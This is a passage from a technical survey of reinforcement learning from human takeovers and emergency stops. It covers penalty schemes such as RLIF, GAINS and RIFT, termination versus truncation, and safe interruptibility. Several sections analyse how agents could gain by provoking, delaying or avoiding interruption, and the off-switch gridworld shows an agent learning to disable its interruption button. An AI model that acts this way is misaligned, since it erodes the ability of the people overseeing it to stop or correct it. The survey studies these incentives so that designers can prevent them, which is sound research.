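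This is a modest result. Participants chose between two scenes, with no moving traffic and no penalty for an unnecessary takeover. The study compared a good selection of episodes with a poor one, so it doesn't show how much better the good selection is than no explanation.

A pilot study also suggested a risk that a few vivid clips can distract people from the rest of what they have seen. Participants had to recognise the agent from their summary among others that drove quite differently. If the summary contained a collision, they tended to choose an agent that collided, regardless of its speed or how it changed lanes.

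No experiment has yet combined the work on explanations with the work on hidden costs. Takeovers by well-informed people should make better training data, but the explanations would also change what the agent learns. A passenger who knows that the car brakes in time has less reason to press the button, while one who has just watched it crash may press it at the first wobble. TermPG would learn different costs from these two passengers even if the car drove the same way.

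## Robots that treat a human takeover as a penalty

Many robotics researchers subtract a fixed amount from the reward when an operator takes control, and leave the learning algorithm to identify which behaviour led to the takeover. TermPG, by contrast, estimates how much each action bothered the passenger before it uses the terminations.

Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) took this idea furthest in *RLIF*. Their robot receives a reward of -1 for the step just before a takeover and 0 for every other step, so it earns nothing for doing its task. The operator can take over several times in an episode.

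Luo and colleagues penalize takeovers because people notice mistakes more easily than they correct them. A safety driver may slam on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copied the driver would learn to brake hard at the last moment, whereas a car that loses reward for takeovers can learn to avoid such situations. Imitation methods in the DAgger family, including HG-DAgger, copy the corrections, so their robots cannot improve on the person who corrects them. Luo and colleagues instead use off-policy learning, in which the robot learns about its own policy from data that also contains the operator's actions.

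The highest possible score under this reward is zero, and the robot gets it for any behaviour that nobody interrupts. What the robot learns therefore depends on when people step in.

### A model of when people step in

For their simulations, Luo and colleagues split the person in two. One part is a policy, π_exp, which picks the person's own actions. The other is a value function, Q_ref, which judges actions: Q_ref(s, a) is the return to expect after action a in state s if a reference policy then takes over. The reference policy can be much better than π_exp, just as a passenger who drives badly can still recognise bad driving. If the robot's policy is π, the person takes over with probability

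- β, if Q_ref(s, π_exp(s)) > Q_ref(s, π(s)) + δ;
- 1 - β, otherwise.

The person compares the robot's action with their own. If the robot's is worse by more than a tolerance δ, they take over with probability β, typically 0.95. Otherwise, they take over with probability 1 − β, or one step in twenty.

A robot can't avoid takeovers simply by standing still if the person steps in whenever another action has a higher value. In most states, making progress has a higher value than waiting, so this person takes over from an idle robot almost at once. An operator who steps in only to prevent damage would let the robot idle.

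The model also leads to a guarantee. Let V* be the best possible return on the true task, which the robot never observes, and let V_ref, V_exp and V_robot be the returns of the reference policy, the person's own policy and a robot that has fully learned to avoid takeovers. Then

V* - V_robot ≤ min(V* - V_ref, V* - V_exp) + δε/(1 - γ)

Here ε is the larger of the rates at which the robot's action differs from the person's and from the reference policy's. The robot's return can fall below that of the better of the two policies by at most the last term. If γ is 0.99, δ is 0.1 and ε is 0.2, that term is 2, compared with a maximum return of 100 when rewards are between 0 and 1.

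The theorem requires the person to apply the rule in every state and to find both their own policy and the reference policy acceptable by it. The proof shows that V_robot lies within δε/(1 - γ) of both V_ref and V_exp, so V_ref and V_exp can differ by at most twice that amount, or 4 points in the example. This limit matters because the main reason to prefer this method to imitation is the clumsy operator with excellent judgement. The theorem is of little use for that operator unless δ is large, and then the guarantee is loose.

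Luo and colleagues also replace the rewards of 0 and -1 with 1 and 0 in the proof, since adding a constant should change nothing. By Knox's condition, this holds for the endless task they analyse, but not for robot tasks that can end early. If a walking robot is likely to be taken over three more times, it stands to lose 3 by staying upright, but at most 1 by falling over if the programmer records a fall as a termination. With rewards of 1 and 0, the same robot would get the most reward by staying upright for as long as possible.

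### Simulated experts and a real peg

Luo and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks: turning a pen in a robotic hand, walking on two legs, and hopping on one. Programs of varying skill acted as the expert. Scores for the pen task are success rates, while a score of 100 on the other two tasks matches that of a reference expert.

| Task and the expert's own score | Penalty, takeovers timed by value | Penalty, takeovers at random | HG-DAgger |
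|---|---|---|---|
| Pen, 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 |
| Pen, 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walking, 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 |
| Walking, 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| Hopping, 110 | 109 | 94 | 80 |
| Hopping, 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

A robot supervised by an expert that could barely walk learned to walk as well as the reference expert, while imitation did not come close. But the value function that timed the takeovers in this task came from the expert that scored 110, so the weak expert judged when to take over far better than it walked. When Luo and colleagues replaced that value function with one from an expert that scored 10, the score of the robot supervised by the weakest expert fell from 103 to 34. Even the robot with the strongest expert saw its score fall from 109 to 79.

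The hopping robot scored 75 or more even with random takeovers, which contain no information about which actions were bad. The starting data probably explains some of this. Before training, Luo and colleagues gave the robot 50 recorded expert runs with every reward set to 0, the highest available, so it had highly rewarded examples of good hopping before any takeover.

In the physical tests, a person supervised a robot arm and could take control by touching a 3D mouse. When they did, the program assigned a reward of -1 to the previous step. In one task, the arm had to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres. In the other, it had to hook a piece of cloth and pull it open. After 20 minutes of training, it inserted the peg in 20 of 20 trials, and it later unfolded the cloth in 19 of 20. These are strong results, though a robot with a true success rate of 86% would also succeed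 in all 20 trials about 5% of the time. Episodes lasted at most five seconds, so each takeover came within five seconds of the mistake that caused it.

### Operators who disagree with themselves

The penalty applies to a single step, so it matters whether people take over at a consistent moment. For *GAINS*, two operators each watched 100 videos of failing robots five times and marked when they would intervene. For both operators, the timing of over half the interventions differed by more than 10 frames (about 0.33 seconds) between viewings. For the second operator, 13% differed by more than 100 frames (about 3.3 seconds).

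Luo and colleagues' robot takes ten steps per second, so a third of a second is about three steps and 3.3 seconds is 33. If the same person judged the same mistake by the same robot more than once, they could therefore put the -1 on steps that have little to do with each other. The operators marked recordings and didn't control a robot, and from the second viewing on they could remember the failure that was coming, so live supervision may be more or less consistent than this.

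An ordinary value estimate is an average, so it doesn't show this variation. In a hypothetical example, a robot can push a box quickly or slowly. Pushing it quickly has a return of 8 if the operator lets it happen and -2 if the operator repeatedly takes over, with equal probability. Pushing it slowly always has a return of 3. Both actions have an average return of 3, so a robot that stores only the average for each action can't tell that pushing quickly is riskier.

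GAINS estimates the distribution of returns instead. Two neural networks each output 25 numbers for an action, representing returns from the worst plausible outcome to the best. To compute learning targets, the program pools these 50 numbers and discards the two highest, because such networks tend to overestimate. To choose its next action, the robot samples several actions from its policy and compares only the lower part of each distribution, either the bottom half or the bottom 70%. In the example, the bottom half is -2 for the fast push and 3 for the slow one, so the robot pushes slowly.

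This caution applies to the actions the robot tries, while the policy still trains on average returns. GAINS also leaves the penalty on the last step before the takeover. The method makes the robot less likely to try actions that often precede takeovers, but it doesn't identify which takeovers came late.

GAINS reportedly achieved a 22% higher success rate than RLIF. In this comparison, RLIF also received a reward for success and a penalty for safety violations, because in a test on one task the original version learned mainly to avoid takeovers instead of completing the task. Each success rate in simulation comes from 100 trials without human help, averaged over three training runs. On two physical tasks, picking up a spoon and inserting a USB plug, GAINS passed 90% success within 35 to 60 minutes. Those rates cover only the last 10 training episodes of each of three runs, so one failure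 lowers a run's score by 10 percentage points.

It is less clear how much of the gain comes from handling inconsistent people. The largest reported drop in success in the ablations, 30.7%, came from removing a change to the training loss. That change lets the large reward for success spread faster and has nothing to do with the timing of interventions. Removing the cautious choice of actions lowered success by 13.4%. In the simulations, people decided when to intervene, but trained programs supplied the corrective actions. GAINS itself had trained those programs for the two tasks where it clearly outperformed all the other methods, arranging boxes and straightening a rope.

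### What if a takeover ended the episode?

In the physical GAINS tests, the robot receives +10 for success, −1 for the step before a takeover, and −0.05 for each of the other steps to discourage dawdling. These rewards are harmless only because the episode continues after a takeover.

Suppose instead that the episode ended at the takeover and the programmer recorded a termination. A robot that expects n more steps without success would lose 0.05n by carrying on and 1 by provoking a takeover. Without discounting, provoking a takeover is better once n exceeds 20. With the discount factor that GAINS uses, 0.97, distant steps count for less and the threshold rises to 30. A chance of success also favors carrying on. A robot facing 40 more steps should carry on if it has more than a 10% chance of succeeding at the end.

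Takeovers do not end episodes in GAINS. After a takeover the robot resumes and the penalty of 0.05 per step continues, so the robot can't avoid the penalty by provoking a takeover. The robot also gets no direct credit for the operator's help, because the algorithm estimates the value of the next state from what the robot's own policy would do there.

In the simulated tasks, a safety violation, such as leaving the workspace, ends the episode. It carries a penalty of 1, the same as a takeover, while ordinary steps carry none. A robot facing three more takeovers and no success would therefore lose less reward by driving out of the workspace, if the program treats this as a termination. Early in training on the box task, a robot might well be in this position, because operators could take over up to 15 times per episode. Once its chance of earning the +10 for success exceeds 20%, continuing has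 the higher expected reward, even with three more takeovers. The final GAINS policy for that task committed no safety violations, so any such incentive did not last.

### Spreading the penalty over several steps

When nobody knows which step caused a takeover, a designer can spread the penalty over several steps. *Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026) subtracts 0.05, 0.03 and 0.018 from the rewards for the last three steps before a takeover, starting with the most recent. The penalty is smaller for earlier steps because they are less likely to be the cause. It applies only to the first two takeovers in an episode, so frequent takeovers can't outweigh the reward for the task.

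Two takeovers subtract only about 0.2 in total, compared with +10 for success and -2 for a failed episode. So a robot in this scheme has no reason to fail on purpose to escape further takeovers, though a robot in the GAINS simulation might. With a discount factor of 0.97, finishing the task one step late can reduce the return by 0.3, more than the two takeovers do.

Iavorskaia and colleagues start with a policy trained to imitate 20 demonstrations, freeze it, and train a second policy to add corrections to its actions. On five tasks with a physical arm, involving pegs, a ventilation lid and a cable, the final success rates were between 88% and 100%. HIL-SERL, a well-known system that learns from operators' corrections but does not penalize takeovers, matched these rates on the easier peg task but never completed the cable tasks.

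Most of that difference has other causes, such as the frozen policy. To isolate the penalty, Iavorskaia and colleagues removed it on the easier peg task. The robot had reached 100% in 8 minutes with the penalty, but without it was at 92% after 30 minutes and still needed regular help. That is a surprisingly large effect for a deduction of a tenth of a point. When the researchers kept the penalty but no longer had the robot imitate the operator's corrections, it was at only 20%.

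The test didn't compare the fading penalty with a single deduction on the last step, so it supports having a penalty but not spreading it. At seven steps per second, three steps cover 0.43 seconds, which is enough for some of the variation in the GAINS videos, but an intervention that comes 3.3 seconds late is off by 23 steps.

### Learning from the correction instead of the timing

Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, attach no penalty to a takeover. Their robot receives +10 for success and -0.05 for any other step, whoever is in control. It learns from what the operator does after taking over, but operators do some things badly.

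Their program fits a normal distribution to the operator's actions in each kind of state. The distribution is narrow when people reach for an object, because they move in much the same way, and wide when they try to hang a decorative knot on a small hook, because they fumble. The program keeps the robot close to the human average where the distribution is narrow and lets it follow its own value estimates where it is wide. A separate network learns how strictly to enforce this in each state.

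The robot succeeded in all 15 test trials of the knot task. HG-DAgger, which also imitated the operator's fumbling, succeeded in about half, and HIL-SERL in none. The method also coped better with a poor operator. When a skilled and an unskilled person each trained a robot to push a T-shaped block, the method's success rate stayed around 74%. HG-DAgger averaged 63%, and its lower confidence bound was as low as 40%.

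Zhao and colleagues found that the timing of takeovers strongly affected training even without a penalty, so they gave their operators rules. The operator completes the first three to five episodes by hand. After that, when the robot goes badly astray, the operator lets it explore until time runs out. If it goes astray twice at the same place, the operator takes over earlier in the next episode, at the point where the trouble began.

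These rules are sensible, but they would mislead a robot that learns from takeover penalties. The robot receives no penalty for its first serious mistake, because nobody intervenes. Later, the operator may take over at the first sign of trouble and penalise a step that was still harmless. The meaning of a button press depends on the operator's instructions, and no learning algorithm has access to them.

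Teegavarapu and colleagues go further and give the robot a small bonus for each action a person takes on its behalf, which encourages it to try similar actions itself. An ordinary algorithm would pass the bonus back to the step that caused the takeover. With a bonus of 0.5, the robot would gain 5, before discounting, by provoking a ten-step takeover. To prevent this, the researchers keep two value estimates. One includes the bonus and guides the choice of action, while the other leaves it out and supplies the value of every next state. The bonus therefore counts only on the operator's own steps. In their simulations, a version with a single estimate performed worse as the bonus grew.

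The five methods attach different meanings to the same event:

| Work | What a takeover is taken to mean | What the robot receives |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | The last action was clearly worse than the person's own choice | -1 on the step before |
| *GAINS* | Something went wrong at an uncertain moment | -1 on the step before, within a distribution of returns |
| Iavorskaia and colleagues | The last few actions probably share the blame | Up to -0.05 on each of three steps, at most twice |
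| Zhao and colleagues | The person's actions are worth copying where people are consistent | No change in reward |
| Teegavarapu and colleagues | Progress has stalled, and the person's actions are worth exploring | A bonus on the person's steps |

The first and last rows are compatible because they concern different steps. A robot could lose reward for the action that led to a takeover and gain reward for the actions that followed.

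### Does a takeover express a reward or a forecast?

A more basic objection to the penalty is that a takeover reflects the operator's estimate of value, meaning expected future reward, rather than an immediate reward. An operator who grabs the controls because the gripper is drifting towards a glass is predicting damage that hasn't happened yet. The penalty treats this prediction as a reward for the last action, and the algorithm then adds it to its separate estimate of future reward.

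If the operator's forecast is wrong, the error becomes part of the robot's goal. Suppose a robot can push a peg straight into a hole, which works in 60% of attempts, or tilt it first, which works in 95%. The operator takes over whenever a straight push jams, which happens in 40% of attempts. She expects tilted pegs to jam too, and interrupts half of those attempts before they can finish. If the only reward is a penalty of -1 for each takeover, pushing straight has an expected reward of -0.4 and tilting has -0.5. The robot therefore learns to push straight, even though tilting works more often, and successful insertions can't correct this because they earn no reward.

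A correct forecast can also give the robot a reason to delay a takeover. If the peg has slipped and the attempt can no longer succeed, the robot does best by looking as though it might still recover, because this postpones the takeover. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Luo and colleagues used and ten steps per second, a three-second delay reduces the discounted penalty for a takeover from 1 to 0.74.

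Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) describe a related problem in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. A reward function often mixes what people want for its own sake with what they want as a means to it. In their simple example, an agent performs poorly on the true reward if the reward it maximises confuses the two even slightly. They don't study takeovers, so this is only an analogy, but an operator leaves the robot alone because the work is going well, and a robot rewarded for being left alone treats that sign of good work as the goal.

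One reply is that reinforcement learning is designed to pass a penalty back to the earlier actions that led to it. Once the peg has slipped, every available action leads to a takeover, so the penalty doesn't favour any of them much. Bootstrapping lowers the value of the slipped state, and then the value of the action that caused the slip. This works if takeovers follow slips reliably and the robot sees enough of them. The timing data from GAINS suggests it may need to see a great many.

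Defenders of the penalty can also cite Luo and colleagues' model, in which a person who takes over is judging a single action. The person compares two actions in the same state, taking the future into account equally for both. The penalty then resembles the advantage scores that Knox and colleagues studied, which are never positive, so a robot can safely add them up. If every state has an acceptable action, even a robot with a discount factor of 0 would learn the same behaviour.

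The best evidence so far is against the idea that people behave like this. Teegavarapu and colleagues based their finding about stalled progress on about 200,000 steps recorded while eight participants supervised simulated robots on three tasks. The ratio of the value of the robot's action to that of the best action was nearly the same at takeovers as at other times. A model based on stalls, in which the value of the robot's situation stops rising, ranked six learning algorithms in the same order as tests with real people did, while a model based on bad actions matched those tests less well. When four people supervised robots that learned from the penalty alone, the robots failed to learn the tasks in the time available.

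This is hard to reconcile with the peg task, where the robot succeeded in 20 out of 20 attempts, but the tasks were different. In a five-second episode, a bad action and a stall are almost the same thing, while one of the tasks where the penalty failed took about 400 steps. The values in the study also came from a trained program, and the participants may have judged single actions by a different standard.

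Another option is to accept the objection and keep the takeover out of the reward. According to Teegavarapu and colleagues, earlier work by Spencer and colleagues used interventions to constrain the robot's value function directly. A takeover shows that the person considers a situation bad, but no penalty accumulates from step to step. *UniIntervene++* gives the decision about help to a second program, which chooses between the robot's policy and two kinds of automated assistance. That program incurs a penalty for each call for help, while the robot's own reward stays the same. Human takeovers remain an outside safety measure and carry no penalty.

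The most common response in practice is to add a task reward that is much larger than the penalty. In the peg example, suppose success earns 10. Pushing straight is then worth 6 - 0.4, or 5.6. When the operator takes over a tilted attempt, the episode continues, so the algorithm still counts the value of completing the tilt, which it can learn from the attempts that the operator allowed to finish. Tilting is worth 9.5 - 0.5, or 9, so the robot learns to tilt despite the operator's mistaken forecast. If each takeover ended the episode as a termination, half of the tilted attempts would earn only the penalty. Tilting would then be worth 4.25, and the robot would go back to pushing straight.

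## Emergency stops recorded as terminations or as truncations

In the peg example, the robot learned to tilt only because the episode continued after each takeover. An emergency stop ends the run, so nobody sees what would have happened next, and the programmer has to decide what value to assign to the missing part. Pronovost and colleagues faced this choice while looking for a way to learn from emergency stops when the true reward is unknown.

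The agent starts with a prior policy, usually one trained to imitate demonstrations. An expert watches the agent and can press an emergency stop. The main test is Lunar Lander, a game in which a small spacecraft has to land on a pad. If the expert stops the lander whenever it descends too fast near the ground, the agent can avoid being stopped by landing gently or by never going near the ground.

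### How much a stop leaves open

To measure this ambiguity, Pronovost and colleagues describe a policy by the discounted share of time it spends on each action in each state:

d(s, a) = (1 - γ) × the sum over all steps t of γᵗ × the probability of taking action a in state s at step t

The shares d(s, a) add up to 1. If the expert stops action a in state s with probability φ(s, a), the policy's stop rate is the sum of d(s, a)φ(s, a) over all states and actions. The shares that policies can achieve form a polytope, a solid with flat faces. Because the stop rate is a weighted sum of the shares, the shares of the policies with the lowest rate form one of its faces, which may be as small as an edge or a corner.

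In a constructed example, a car can park, drive gently or tailgate, and the expert stops only tailgating. Any policy that never tailgates therefore has a stop rate of zero, whether it parks, drives gently or mixes the two. If the true reward is 1 per step for driving gently and 0 for parking, these policies can differ by up to 1 per step, but the stops don't indicate which is better. If the expert stopped every action except the best one, only the policy that always takes that action would have a stop rate of zero.

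An algorithm that only avoids stops still ends up somewhere on the face. The takeover penalty of Luo and colleagues, which Pronovost and colleagues adapt to stops as their baseline, comes with a bonus for randomness that is standard in the underlying algorithm. It therefore favours the most random behaviour that nobody stops. Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), their own method, favours behaviour close to the prior policy π₀. It maximises the discounted sum of

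-φ(s, a) - ω × (the distance between the new policy and π₀ in state s)

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two policies choose actions with the same probabilities and positive otherwise. The weight ω sets how much the prior counts.

The main theorem assumes that at least one policy never triggers a stop. As ω shrinks towards zero, RIFT then solves a version of the task restricted to behaviour that never leads to a stop. This also rules out harmless-looking actions that lead to states where a stop is unavoidable. Within those limits, the prior policy π₀ takes the place of the missing reward, and the reward for an action is log π₀(a|s) plus the bonus for randomness. For the baseline, the corresponding reward is zero everywhere.

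Pronovost and colleagues also prove that RIFT's exact solution never has a higher stop rate than the prior. They can't guarantee that it does the task better, because that depends on what the prior contains.

### Correcting the prior policy

RIFT uses residual Q-learning, which adjusts an existing policy (the prior) without knowing the reward that policy was trained on. The algorithm learns a correction Q(s, a), the discounted penalty expected after taking action a in state s, including the penalty for straying from the prior later. It then multiplies each action's prior probability by exp(Q/ω) and rescales the results to sum to 1.

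For example, suppose the prior descends fast with probability 0.6 and slowly with probability 0.4. The correction is -0.5 for the fast descent and 0 for the slow one. With ω at 0.1, the new policy descends fast only 1% of the time. With ω at 1 it does so 48% of the time, and with ω at 100 it stays close to the prior's 60%. When ω is small, the prior mainly affects the choice between actions that have the same correction.

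In the experiments, a program trained on the true reward acted as the expert. It stopped the agent when the agent's action was worth less than the expert's own by more than a threshold. For Lunar Lander, the thresholds were 5, 3 and 1, and lower thresholds gave more information. The expert also supplied the demonstrations for the prior policies. In the main Lunar Lander test, the prior landed successfully about half the time.

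The advantage of adding a prior was largest when the stops contained little information. It also held up when Pronovost and colleagues made the expert slow or unreliable:

| Expert's behaviour | Success, baseline | Success, RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 62% | 99% |
| Stops 8 steps late | 27% | 100% |
| Stops 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| Misses 80% of the steps that call for a stop | 31% | 99% |
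| Misses 99% of them | 20% | 95% |
| False alarm in 80% of runs | 47% | 92% |
| False alarm in 98% of runs | 43% | 78% |
| False alarm in 99% of runs | 59% | 61% |

False alarms do more damage than missed stops because each one prevents the agent from seeing the rest of the run. Pronovost and colleagues claim a statistically significant improvement even under heavy noise, but that can't be true of the last row, where the margins of error are 24 and 17 percentage points. The delay tests also appear to use one delay at a time, whereas the operators' timing in the GAINS study varied from one viewing to the next.

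Other tests used simple hand-written stop rules. Both methods learned to avoid the stops, but the baseline did so by staying away from the ground, while RIFT generally landed. One rule was so strict that it would have stopped the expert too. Under that rule, RIFT descended more slowly than in any demonstration and sometimes circled back for a second attempt.

RIFT failed when the prior added no useful information. With a prior that had learned only from the stops, RIFT brought no meaningful benefit over the baseline, even though that prior succeeded about half the time. With a random prior, RIFT did worse than the baseline.

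### A stop with no penalty attached

Recording an expert's emergency stop as a termination seems natural because the stop ends the run. Pronovost and colleagues tested this in Lunar Lander with the reward for interventions set to zero throughout. The stops carried no penalty, so the agent should have kept to its prior policy, but it drifted away from that policy and learned to avoid stops, and its success rate collapsed.

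They plot the stop rate and the success rate over training but don't report numbers for either. They typically ran each experiment with 5 to 10 random seeds but don't say how many they used for this one. The test is therefore better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. Taken alone, the collapse could also have come from unstable training, which they saw on another task with no penalty until they changed how the program represented the prior. The falling stop rate is harder to explain that way.

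The mechanism lies in the learning target. Suppose the last step earned a reward of 1, γ is 0.99, and the next state is worth 50:

- A termination gives a target of 1.
- A truncation gives a target of 1 + 0.99 × 50, or 50.5.

The difference, 49.5, is the implicit price of this stop.

In the experiment, the reward for interventions was zero, so the lost value must have come from elsewhere. Pronovost and colleagues attribute it to other reward terms that the agent can't collect after the episode ends. Two such terms remain: a score for agreeing with the prior and a bonus for randomness. In their theory, these have equal weights and cancel out, so an agent that follows its prior exactly earns 0 per step and loses nothing from an ending worth 0. But their listed settings let the program adjust the weight of the randomness bonus during training, so the two may not cancel.

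In a constructed example, the prior picks one action 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and agreement with the prior has a weight of 1. The most the agent can earn then depends on the weight of the randomness bonus:

| Weight of the randomness bonus | Best total per step | Value of continuing forever, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | -0.10 | -9.9 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 47.0 |

With a weight of 2, the agent loses 47 from a termination, so it avoids stops. This would explain what happened in Lunar Lander, though the paper doesn't test it. With a weight of 0.5, the agent would gain from a stop and might provoke one. Pronovost and colleagues conclude that early termination alone makes a policy avoid interventions no matter what. That is too general, because the effect depends on whether the agent expects to gain or lose by continuing.

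### Putting the objection into the reward

RIFT records the stop as a truncation and gives the expert's objection a reward of its own. If e is 1 when the expert presses the stop and 0 otherwise, the target is

-e + γV(s′)

instead of just -e. With the task reward of 1 from the earlier example added, the target after a stop is 49.5, compared with 50.5 after an ordinary step. The stop now costs exactly 1, however much future reward the agent expected.

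Pronovost and colleagues also have a theoretical reason not to record emergency stops as terminations. Residual Q-learning assumes that actions lead to the same next states as in the task the prior policy was made for. A termination replaces the next state with a terminal state, which in effect gives the agent a different task.

When stops are recorded as truncations, adding a constant to every reward is also harmless, because the value estimates treat the run as one that never ends. For example, subtracting 3 from every reward no longer gives the agent a reason to seek a stop to avoid further negative rewards.

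But the designer then has to choose the size of the penalty. In the constructed drive, fast driving earns 1 more per step than gentle driving but raises the nervous passenger's chance of a stop by 0.049. If the programmer records stops as truncations, gentle driving is better only when the stop penalty exceeds 1/0.049, or about 20.4. For the tolerant passenger, the penalty has to exceed 111. A penalty of 1 is enough for RIFT partly because it has to outweigh only the prior, not a task reward.

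### Time limits and the two flags

The same choice arose earlier with time limits. Training programs often cut off an episode after a set number of steps, such as 1,000, so that the agent can start again somewhere else. Pardo and colleagues distinguished time limits that are part of the task from those used only for training.

Pardo and colleagues demonstrated the difference in a small grid world with two goals, one worth 50 and the other 20. Each move gave a reward of −1, and every episode ended after three steps. An agent that recorded the limit as a termination and couldn't observe the time remaining always headed for the nearer goal, even when it couldn't get there in time. When it could observe the time remaining, it stayed put if time was too short. With the limit recorded as a truncation, the agent headed for the more valuable goal, as it should if the limit exists only during training.

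Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, showed the same contrast. When the time limit was treated as a truncation, it trained in episodes of only 200 steps but learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. When the limit was part of the task and the robot could observe the time remaining, it learned to throw itself forward at the last moment to gain distance. Each behaviour was right for its task. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) later found that bootstrapping at time limits significantly improved results for several simulated walkers, particularly those that often reached the limit.

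For the agent without a clock, the same position sometimes gets the target r and sometimes r + γV(s′), so its estimate settles on an average that is wrong in both cases. A person's stop can cause the same problem if the agent can't observe what leads up to it. TermPG receives the accumulated cost as an extra input, which serves the same purpose as a clock by indicating how close the passenger is to losing patience.

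For years, standard software made this mistake easy. Gym, the predecessor of Gymnasium, returned a single flag, "done", for every kind of ending. In July 2022, Gym's maintainers checked the top four search results for tutorials on the deep Q-network, a standard algorithm, and found that only one handled the two endings correctly, according to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*. They replaced the flag with two, "terminated" and "truncated". They had considered encoding both meanings in one flag, but old programs would then have kept running without distinguishing the two endings.

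Another error can occur when the environment restarts itself after an episode ends, because the observation it returns belongs to the next episode. *Jaxnasium* (2026), a newer library, stores the last observation of the old episode separately so that the algorithm can bootstrap from the right state. Suppose a stop comes in a state worth 50, and a fresh start is worth 80. A program that used the wrong observation would compute a target of 80.2 instead of 50.5, which would make the stop look beneficial.

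The flags' definitions don't specify whether a person's emergency stop should set "terminated" or "truncated". In the example code of the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an empty battery sets "terminated" and a step limit sets "truncated". The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* treats a robot that falls over as a termination and one that leaves its permitted area as a truncation. Of these cases, leaving the area is most like an emergency stop, because the robot could have carried on.

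If a stop for leaving the area is recorded as a truncation with no penalty, the robot loses no reward by leaving. Kobayashi's hanging robot kept repeating its failure under ordinary bootstrapping for the same reason. Some designers want an agent that is indifferent to being stopped, but those who want it to learn from the stop have to add a penalty.

### When the stop really ends the work

Truncation suits a stop that exists only during training. Pronovost and colleagues measure success with the expert's stops switched off, so a run the expert cut short would have continued in use.

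If the passenger keeps the button after training, a stop is a real loss of future reward, as in the TerMDP, so termination is the accurate record. In the constructed drive, a car trained with truncations and no penalty drives fast even with the nervous passenger on board, although gentle driving would return nearly three times as much under the car's own reward function. It drives fast because its value estimates include reward from after the stop.

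A safety driver on a test route can press the same button to stop for lunch or because a paying passenger would have got out at that point. The lunch stop should be recorded as a truncation, and the other as a termination, because the future reward would also be lost in real use. The programmer can record the two correctly only if the driver notes why she pressed the button.

### A value for a state from which nobody continued

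When a stop is recorded as a truncation, training relies on V(s′), the estimated value of the state where the stop occurred. If the expert always intervenes at the same point, no run continues from there, so the neural network estimates the value from similar states and no later experience corrects the estimate.

Suppose an expert stops a lander one step before a crash worth -100. The state looks much like a safe one, so the network values it at 50. With a reward of 1, a stop penalty of 1 and a discount of 0.99, the target is 49.5. If the run had continued into the crash, the state's value would have been -100, and the target without a penalty would have been 1 - 99 = -98. The stop penalty would have to be 148.5 to produce the same target.

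The guess can also be too low. RIFT gives a reward of -1 for a stop and 0 otherwise. If the network can't tell the state after the stop from the state before it, the value it learns, ignoring the terms for the prior, satisfies V = -1 + 0.99V, so V = -100. That is the discounted return the agent would get if the expert pressed the button at every step forever, but the expert pressed it only once.

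When an expert sometimes misses a stop or reacts late, some runs continue, and the agent gets experience it would otherwise lack. This may be one reason why missed stops harmed RIFT so little. Pronovost and colleagues also suggest that if the expert takes control after intervening, the program can add the expert's steps to its data as examples without interventions. The agent then sees what can follow a stop, but mostly in states that a competent driver would reach.

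In a simulator, the programmer can save a copy of the run at the moment of the stop and let the agent continue from it, but doing the same with a physical robot at the top of a staircase would mean letting the robot fall.

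## Agents designed to neither seek nor avoid interruption

An agent neither gains nor loses by being stopped if stops are treated as truncations and carry no penalty. This helps a designer who fears that the agent will tamper with the stop button. Leike and colleagues point out that if shutdown gives a return of 0, an agent that expects any other return has a reason to prevent or cause it.

"AI Safety Gridworlds" (2017) includes an off-switch environment that tests whether an agent neither seeks nor avoids interruption. A robot has to cross a warehouse through a narrow corridor to reach a goal. One cell in the corridor interrupts the robot with 50% probability, which represents a person turning it off so that it doesn't collide with other workers. An interrupted robot stays in that cell until the episode ends, after at most 100 steps. The robot can disable the interruption by stepping on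 a button, but the button is off the direct route.

The robot earns 50 at the goal and -1 at every step, including the steps it spends frozen. Suppose the direct route takes 8 steps and the detour over the button adds 4. Without discounting, the direct route returns 42 without an interruption and -100 with one, for an average of -29. The detour always returns 38, so the robot earns much more on average by disabling the switch. The hidden performance function counts only the episodes without an interruption, where the direct route scores higher, at 42 compared with 38.

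Leike and colleagues trained two then-recent agents, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. A2C, which learns about the policy it is currently following, learned to press the button, while Rainbow, an extended deep Q-network, ignored it.

Rainbow's result depended on which action it recorded during an interruption. When an interrupted robot tried to go left out of the cell, the program replaced the move with "up", which kept the robot where it was. Leike and colleagues had to change their code so that Rainbow recorded "up" as its action. If it had recorded "left", every interrupted episode would have added dozens of examples in which going left achieved nothing, and the corridor would have seemed like a place where the robot gets stuck.

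### What safe interruptibility requires

The theory behind this result comes from *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016), which examines how a person could repeatedly interrupt a learning agent without changing what it learns to do. In a simplified version of their example, a robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for fetching a box from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so the trip earns no reward. Fetching therefore averages 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors. The person only wanted to keep the robot dry, but the interruptions made sorting the more rewarding task.

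Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designer has already written the correct reward function. On that assumption, an interruption contains no information about the task, and the agent should learn as if it had never happened.

Their formal model describes an interruption with three components. I(s) is the probability that state s calls for an interruption, π_INT is the policy that then controls the agent, and θₜ is the probability that the agent obeys at time t. If π is the agent's own policy, it takes action a in state s with probability

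θₜI(s)π_INT(a|s) + (1 - θₜI(s))π(a|s)

The policy π is safely interruptible if, for every choice of I and π_INT, some sequence of θₜ rising towards 1 lets the agent learn the task. Learning the task means that, from wherever the interruptions have left the agent, the value of π eventually matches that of the best possible policy, assuming no more interruptions follow.

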